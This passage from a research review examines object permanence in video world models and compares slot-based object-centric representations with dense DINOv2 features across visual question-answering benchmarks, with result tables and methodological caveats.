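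Their evidence comes from one rendering program, with one path and one speed for the ball. With 60 scenes per point, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They did not test the original models in the same way on real videos of hidden objects. Nor did they test a slot model or another model with a built-in memory, which would show how high a model can score on this test. The predictor trained on jumping objects also kept a stationary hidden ball in 88–100% of scenes, so the test cannot clearly separate learned permanence from familiarity with the renderer and a tendency to copy the last view.

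Training can also make a model worse on some tests. Xie and Alanwar trained both the encoder and the predictor to remember coins in filmed hands, and the resulting models distinguished hands that held a coin from empty ones on a small set of new clips. But the models' IntPhys scores fell to 27–31%, well below chance.

### When the camera looks away

An object can also disappear from view because the camera turns away. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 video generators, including diffusion models, on such cases. In one, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. The researchers generated 9,600 videos, and in 2,073 of them the target left the view and returned clearly enough to judge.

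Lu and colleagues report that the generators tend to resume an event from where it was when the target left the view. They scored the outcome by asking a vision-language model yes-or-no questions and averaging the probabilities it gave to the correct answers. A larger version of the generator Wan brought the target back more often than the smaller version (in 18.2% of videos compared with 13.8%), but scored slightly lower on the target's final state (0.62 compared with 0.66). This score covers only videos in which the target returned, so the drop may be due to the two versions being scored on different sets of videos.

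Changes in place, such as an object folding or tipping over, were the hardest for the models. They lowered the score for the returned state by 0.068 on average, while adding movement to another place raised it by 0.038. Gen3C, which keeps a 3D record of the scene, brought targets back in 73% of videos. It scored 0.71 when the target had moved and 0.56 when the target had changed in place. Lu and colleagues argue that generators need a memory of what has changed as well as where things were, and a training objective that rewards the correct final state.

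This agrees with Xie and Alanwar's finding that larger models do not necessarily keep hidden objects better. But in their test moving objects were harder than stationary ones, while in Lu and colleagues' test movement helped. The two tests use different events, and a generator may complete much of a movement before the camera turns away. A wrong outcome also does not prove that the generator has lost the information, since Esmati and colleagues argue that diffusion models encode physics that does not appear correctly in their output.

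*World Observer* (2026) objects that a vision-language model can judge whether an object's return looks natural, but cannot verify where the object went while it was out of view. Lu and colleagues' questions specify the expected outcome, and people's comparisons contradicted the automatic score for the final state in only 8 of 136 pairs. But their scenes have no record of the hidden object's true path, which a physics simulator would provide. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) presents a related benchmark for processes that continue while the view is interrupted.

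*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) tests whether a model can keep several hidden objects apart, which tests with a single ball or cat cannot show. In one task, three balls of different colours pass behind a screen and must come out in the same lanes. In the published example, a video model trained for object permanence returned all three correctly, while the generator Seedance 2.5 did not. In another task, a ball is under one of several cups, and the model must update the ball's location when that cup moves. These tasks require a model to remember which object is where, as well as that something is hidden.

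## What slots add to features that already hold objects

Although V-JEPA 2 often loses an object once something covers it, the patch tokens of generic encoders contain a lot of information about each visible object, so slots might add little. Researchers test this by computing slots from a pretrained encoder's patch tokens and comparing the slots with the full grid of tokens (the dense features). The usual method is DINOSAUR, which runs Slot Attention on the tokens of a frozen DINO model and trains the slots to rebuild those tokens instead of the pixels. DINOSAURv2 does the same with DINOv2.

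Slots computed from a frozen encoder's tokens cannot contain more information about an image than the tokens do. They can lose some of it, but they can make the rest easier to use. Suppose a large red square covers 40 patches and a small red circle covers six. To count the red objects from dense features, a network has to work out that 46 red tokens belong to two objects. With one slot per object, it only has to count the red slots. So if a network gives better answers from slots than from the tokens, the gain comes from how the slots organize the information.

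### Fifteen representations and 684 readers

*Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering* (Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 kinds of image representation by training a second network, the reader, to answer questions from each. A typical question asks how many small green objects share the purple cube's material. The reader is a transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers that takes the image representation and an encoding of the question, then picks an answer from a fixed list. The images came from Multi-dSprites, CLEVR, CLEVRTex (a version of CLEVR with varied textures), and the photograph collections GQA and VQA-v2. The researchers trained 684 readers in total.

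With the 15-layer reader, dense features from DINOv2, MAE and CLIP did about as well as the best slot models on rendered images, or slightly better. But reading them took more computation, because a transformer's computation grows with the number of tokens. Some slot models reached similar accuracy with much less.

The most informative comparison is between DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2, which builds its slots from DINOv2's tokens. On CLEVRTex, Multi-dSprites and GQA, the two-layer reader answered better from the slots than from DINOv2's dense features. With five layers, it did almost as well from the dense features. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that the dense features contain the relevant information in a "less explicit" form, much as Dittadi and colleagues concluded about autoencoders. On CLEVR, however, DINOSAURv2 did slightly worse than DINOv2 and was very sensitive to its training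 settings.

DINOSAURv2 also had the advantage of training its slot module on images from each test collection, while DINOv2 stayed unchanged, so some of the gain may come from adapting to those images.

Scene vectors did much worse than slots or token grids. Even when the researchers gave a VAE a 20-layer reader, eight times as many images and five times as many training steps, it did worse than Slot Attention or DINOv2 with two-layer readers. The VAE may have lost some details, but the result also suggests that a grid of tokens already provides much of what slots do.

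### Attribute combinations absent from training

If the built-in view is right, slots should help most with unfamiliar combinations of familiar features. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, using three rendered worlds: CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR (which shows vehicles) and MOVi-C. In their CLEVRTex world, eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials make 192 possible objects. A fifth of these appear only in the test. The easy, medium and hard training sets use 80%, 40% and 20% of the 192. Super-CLEVR has many more combinations, and its training shares are 10%, 5% and 1%.

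Each training set has 40,000 images of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per image. DINOv2 represents an image with 256 tokens of 384 numbers each. DINOSAURv2 uses seven slots of 256 numbers each, or about 1/55 as many numbers in total. The readers have two or five layers.

Slots might help only because there are few of them, so Kapl and colleagues also shortened the dense features in two other ways. One was k-means, which clusters the tokens by similarity and keeps the cluster averages. The other was a cross-attention layer, trained together with the reader, in which seven learned queries each take their own weighted average of the tokens. For comparison, an "oracle" reader received the true attributes of every visible object, and another reader received only the question. The table gives accuracy in percent on the withheld CLEVRTex objects.

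| Input to the reader | Tokens | Small reader: easy | Medium | Hard | Large reader: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | 42.1 | 41.5 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| DINOv2, dense | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| DINOSAURv2, slots | 7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| DINOv2, cross-attention | 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
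| DINOv2, k-means | 7 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 46.9 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 46.4 |
| DINOv2, k-means | 128 | 68.4 | 60.0 | 49.4 | 80.6 | 66.0 | 54.1 |
| True attributes (oracle) | varies | 94.6 | 89.0 | 70.2 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 |

With the small reader, slots scored 7.0 points higher than dense features in the easy setting, about 12 points higher in the medium one and 5.6 points higher in the hard one. With the large reader, slots scored 2.9 points lower in the easy setting, 3.0 points higher in the medium one and matched dense features in the hard one. With 11 slots instead of seven, the large reader scored 85.7% in the easy setting, slightly above its score with dense features.

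Support is much weaker in the other two worlds, where the difference between slots and dense features ranged from −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small reader and from −3.5 to +0.4 with the large one. The pattern was similar for a second encoder, SigLIP2. Its slots were ahead in all nine comparisons with the small reader, but with the large reader they trailed in the hard Super-CLEVR setting (53.5% compared with 54.3%). Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in harder settings, but for DINOv2 and the large reader, the advantage is at most 0.4 points in the hardest setting of each world.

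The controls show that having few tokens is not enough by itself. Seven k-means tokens lost most of the useful information, and cross-attention did worse than slots in every CLEVRTex setting. But neither control fully isolates the slot mechanism, because the slot module had first been trained by reconstruction on each world's images. Kapl and colleagues also trained a cross-attention module in its place and got worse results, but they could not rule out that the cross-attention module needed more tuning.

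The oracle's failures matter more for the built-in view. On familiar objects, the large oracle reader was almost always right. On unfamiliar ones, its accuracy after hard training fell to 76.2% in CLEVRTex, 67.0% in Super-CLEVR and 78.8% in MOVi-C. Perfect slots would not have prevented these errors, because the reader's input already listed each object separately with the correct attributes. The errors arose because the reader had learned rules that did not extend to new combinations.

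Slots saved computation and data. A reader needs about four times as much computation for DINOv2's 256 tokens as for seven slots. In the easy Super-CLEVR setting, dense features needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots, and finished 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. These figures exclude the computation used to train the slot module. In the easy MOVi-C setting, Kapl and colleagues varied the number of training images from 1,024 to 40,000. Slots led at every size with the small reader, and dense features overtook them with the large reader only when trained on all 40,000 images.

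### Language models as readers

*Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) used far more capable readers, pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A small network first learns to convert the visual tokens into a form the language model accepts. The two then train together on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions, most of them about images. The table gives results for Phi-4, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. POPE tests whether the model can tell if an object is present, CV-Bench includes questions about spatial relations, and RefCOCO tests whether the model can locate the object that a phrase describes.

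| Representation | GQA | POPE | CV-Bench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, dense | 61.9 | 86.8 | 62.9 | 65.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 53.7 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 31.0 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 54.3 | 82.5 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| GLASS | 53.4 | 81.6 | 57.3 | 39.3 |

All three slot models build on DINOv2 and did worse than its dense features. The gap was widest on RefCOCO, which suggests that slots lose precise location. That loss would also hurt binding if other language models use position to connect an object to its features, as Qwen2-VL does. Dev and colleagues looked for such a position code inside the language model. The correlation between its activity and the position of the object in question was about 0.25 with dense features and below 0.13 with slots. They used only 197 photographs, so each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.13.

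Seven slots may be too few for a photograph, so Dev and colleagues ran FT-DINOSAUR with 64 and 144 slots. Its scores barely rose, but the model was trained with seven, so this result does not show what a model trained with more slots could do. They also used each slot model's decoder to rebuild the whole grid of DINOv2 tokens from the slots, then retrained the language model on the rebuilt grid. POPE accuracy was 82% to 83%, compared with 86.8% for the original tokens. Both grids were the same size, so the gap was not due to the number of tokens. The slots had lost information that the decoder could not restore.

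To find out what was wrong with the slots, Dev and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced its content with the average of the original DINOv2 tokens inside the mask. For FT-DINOSAUR, this raised CV-Bench accuracy with a seven-billion-parameter reader from 55.5% to 58.5%, close to the 59.2% for dense features. They conclude that the slot encoding itself degrades the representation. But the same replacement made almost no difference for DINOSAURv2. FT-DINOSAUR also fine-tunes its encoder on far fewer images than DINOv2 learned from, so the averages may have helped by restoring DINOv2's original features.

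Dense features did not solve the problem of binding either. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that uses them, scored 78.7% on POPE, and 81.9% when Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in the photograph that the question did not mention. Replacing only the background tokens, after the encoder had processed the photograph, raised the score to 81.5%, so at least some of the interference occurs in the language model. Like the oracle's failures, this result shows that a better visual representation cannot correct every error in the network that uses it.

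### Why slots lead in one test and trail in another

The results of Kapl and colleagues and of Dev and colleagues differ less than the papers' titles suggest, because the studies tested different downstream models. A two-layer network trained from random weights has to learn to group tokens and answer questions at the same time, so it benefits when slots have already grouped the tokens. A large pretrained language model can group the tokens itself and then use the details that slots leave out. Kapl and colleagues found part of this trend between two-layer and five-layer networks.

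*Lost in the Slots* shows the same trend, with slots doing worse relative to dense features as the language model grows. On MME, a broad test of perception, dense features led the best slot model by 114 points with the smallest version of the language model Qwen2.5, by 153 with the middle version and by 253 with the largest. On CV-Bench, two of the three slot models built on DINOv2 were slightly ahead of dense features with the smallest version, but all three were behind with the larger ones. Dev and colleagues take the widening gap as evidence that slots are a poor basis for reasoning. One would also expect the gap to widen if slots mainly make information easier to use, since a stronger language model would benefit less from that.

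The change from rendered scenes to photographs matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two-layer reader in the 2024 study did better with slots on GQA's photographs. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, who had reported advantages for slots, later tested GQA with a language model as the reader in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026). Dense DINOv2 features did better in that test, scoring 49.3%, compared with 47.5% for seven slots and 48.1% for 35 slots.

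Their gap of 1.8 points was much smaller than the roughly eight points Dev and colleagues found with Phi-4. Differences in the set-up could explain this. The slot module had trained on GQA's own images, both representations passed through an adapter that gave the language model 64 tokens, and the encoder was the smallest version of DINOv2.

Compressing features into slots loses more useful detail in photographs. In Kapl and colleagues' scenes, seven slots are enough for up to six objects and a background, and a few attributes describe each object completely. A question about a photograph may concern a small object in a crowd, part of an object or its exact place. Training a slot model to rebuild features gives it no information about which of these details a later question will require.

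The amount and variety of training data also differ. Kapl and colleagues' hardest setting allows very few combinations of attributes, whereas language models and their image instructions cover a great many. If dense features need variety to support new combinations, as the CLEVRTex results suggest, a language-model reader's training data will usually have been varied enough. Researchers could test this directly by training language-model readers on Kapl and colleagues' restricted worlds and evaluating them on the withheld objects.

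Some of the disagreement is only about what counts as good performance. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, ran almost the same kind of test as Dev and colleagues but describe slots as competitive. With a smaller language model, DINOSAURv2 scored 53.2% on GQA and dense DINOv2 scored 57.8%, compared with 38.2% when random noise replaced the image. Seven slots therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement over noise that 196 dense tokens gave, which is impressive compression but still lower accuracy.

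Slots also trailed on tests of how features combine, where they might be expected to help most. In SugarCrepe, the model must choose between a correct caption and one that, for example, swaps two objects' attributes. Singh and colleagues report 76.0% for DINOSAURv2 and 82.1% for dense DINOv2. The objects in these photographs are mostly familiar, so this tests binding more than the handling of new combinations.

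### What the slots show about the features beneath them

When DINOSAURv2 answers a question correctly, the information must already have been in DINOv2's tokens. Its success partly supports the built-in view, because the slots made object information easier for a small downstream model to use. But it also counts against that view, because DINOv2, a generic encoder with no slots, had extracted the information from the pixels.

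At least with current training methods, slot models seem to depend on pretrained encoders to divide photographs into objects. According to *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026), models that learn from scratch both to divide photographs and to represent the pieces produce regions that do not match objects. The models that divide photographs well use frozen encoders already trained on millions of images.

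Seven k-means clusters did far worse than seven slots, so the objects are not already present in the tokens as ready-made clusters. The slot module learned something useful about how to combine the tokens. It learned this without labels, by reconstructing DINOv2's features, so the structure it used came from those features and the images.

Slots did not consistently group patches better than a probe that reads the tokens directly. Dev and colleagues compared a same-object probe on dense DINOv2 features with the masks of three slot models, using COCO photographs with at least five objects. For small objects, the probe classified 79.2% of patch pairs correctly, compared with 74.7% for DINOSAUR and 69.8% for FT-DINOSAUR. For large objects, FT-DINOSAUR did best, at 75.4% to the probe's 71.1%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on human-drawn outlines, and a same-object probe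 can score well from the patches' nearness and category alone.

### Whether segmentation models make slots unnecessary

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other methods have largely achieved the original aim of slot models, a separate representation for each object. A segmentation model can outline every object in the image, and an ordinary encoder can then process each cut-out separately. The outlines are much better than those from slots. On MOVi-E, the best slot model scored 29.9 for overlap with the true masks, while the segmentation models HQES and SAM scored 63.8 and 69.7 without training on those scenes.

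They then used the cut-outs to classify photographs with misleading backgrounds. Their method places each object on plain grey, enlarges it to fill the frame and classifies only the foreground object. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, the encoder CLIP scored 83.6% on the hardest group of images. With cut-outs, it scored 92.1% using FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% using HQES's.

Those two scores depend on choosing the foreground object using the correct label, which a real system would not have. Without the label, the scores were 83.8% and 86.8%. On another dataset, ImageNet-9, cut-outs chosen without the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%. Rubinstein and colleagues call the choice of the relevant object an unsolved problem. They want researchers to work on such uses of object representations instead of competing to produce better masks.

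One reply is that the success of segmentation models does not show whether objects are a structure that learners find in the data. HQES learned from 151,000 images with masks, so its success shows that a network can learn to divide scenes as its labels do. Slot models are supposed to discover objects without such labels. Rubinstein and colleagues answer that this restriction is unnecessary, since infants also have motion, depth and other senses to learn from. That is a good argument for using more kinds of data, but infants do not learn from outlines of every object, so the source of the masks still matters to this question.

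A good mask also does not guarantee useful content. In the part-whole study, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that the model with the best score on one measure of segmentation wrote slightly worse captions than ordinary DINOSAURv2. Singh and colleagues found that FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks of four slot models but the lowest accuracy at answering questions. Cut-outs lose information too, because cropping and enlarging an object removes its position and size. A system would need to recover both from the mask to answer questions such as "what is left of the cup?"

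These results also support part of Rubinstein and colleagues' case, because they show that mask scores measure progress poorly. Rubinstein and colleagues also complained of little evidence that object-centric methods need fewer examples. Kapl and colleagues have since provided some, but only for rendered worlds whose images the slot module had already been trained on.

Better masks help when the content stays the same. When Dev and colleagues averaged the original DINOv2 tokens within each model's masks, the CV-Bench score was 58.5% with FT-DINOSAUR's better masks and 56.2% with DINOSAURv2's. The obvious next experiment is to average DINOv2's tokens within a segmentation model's masks. If a language model did as well with those few tokens as with the full grid, the weakness of current slots would lie in how they are learned, not in using one vector per object.
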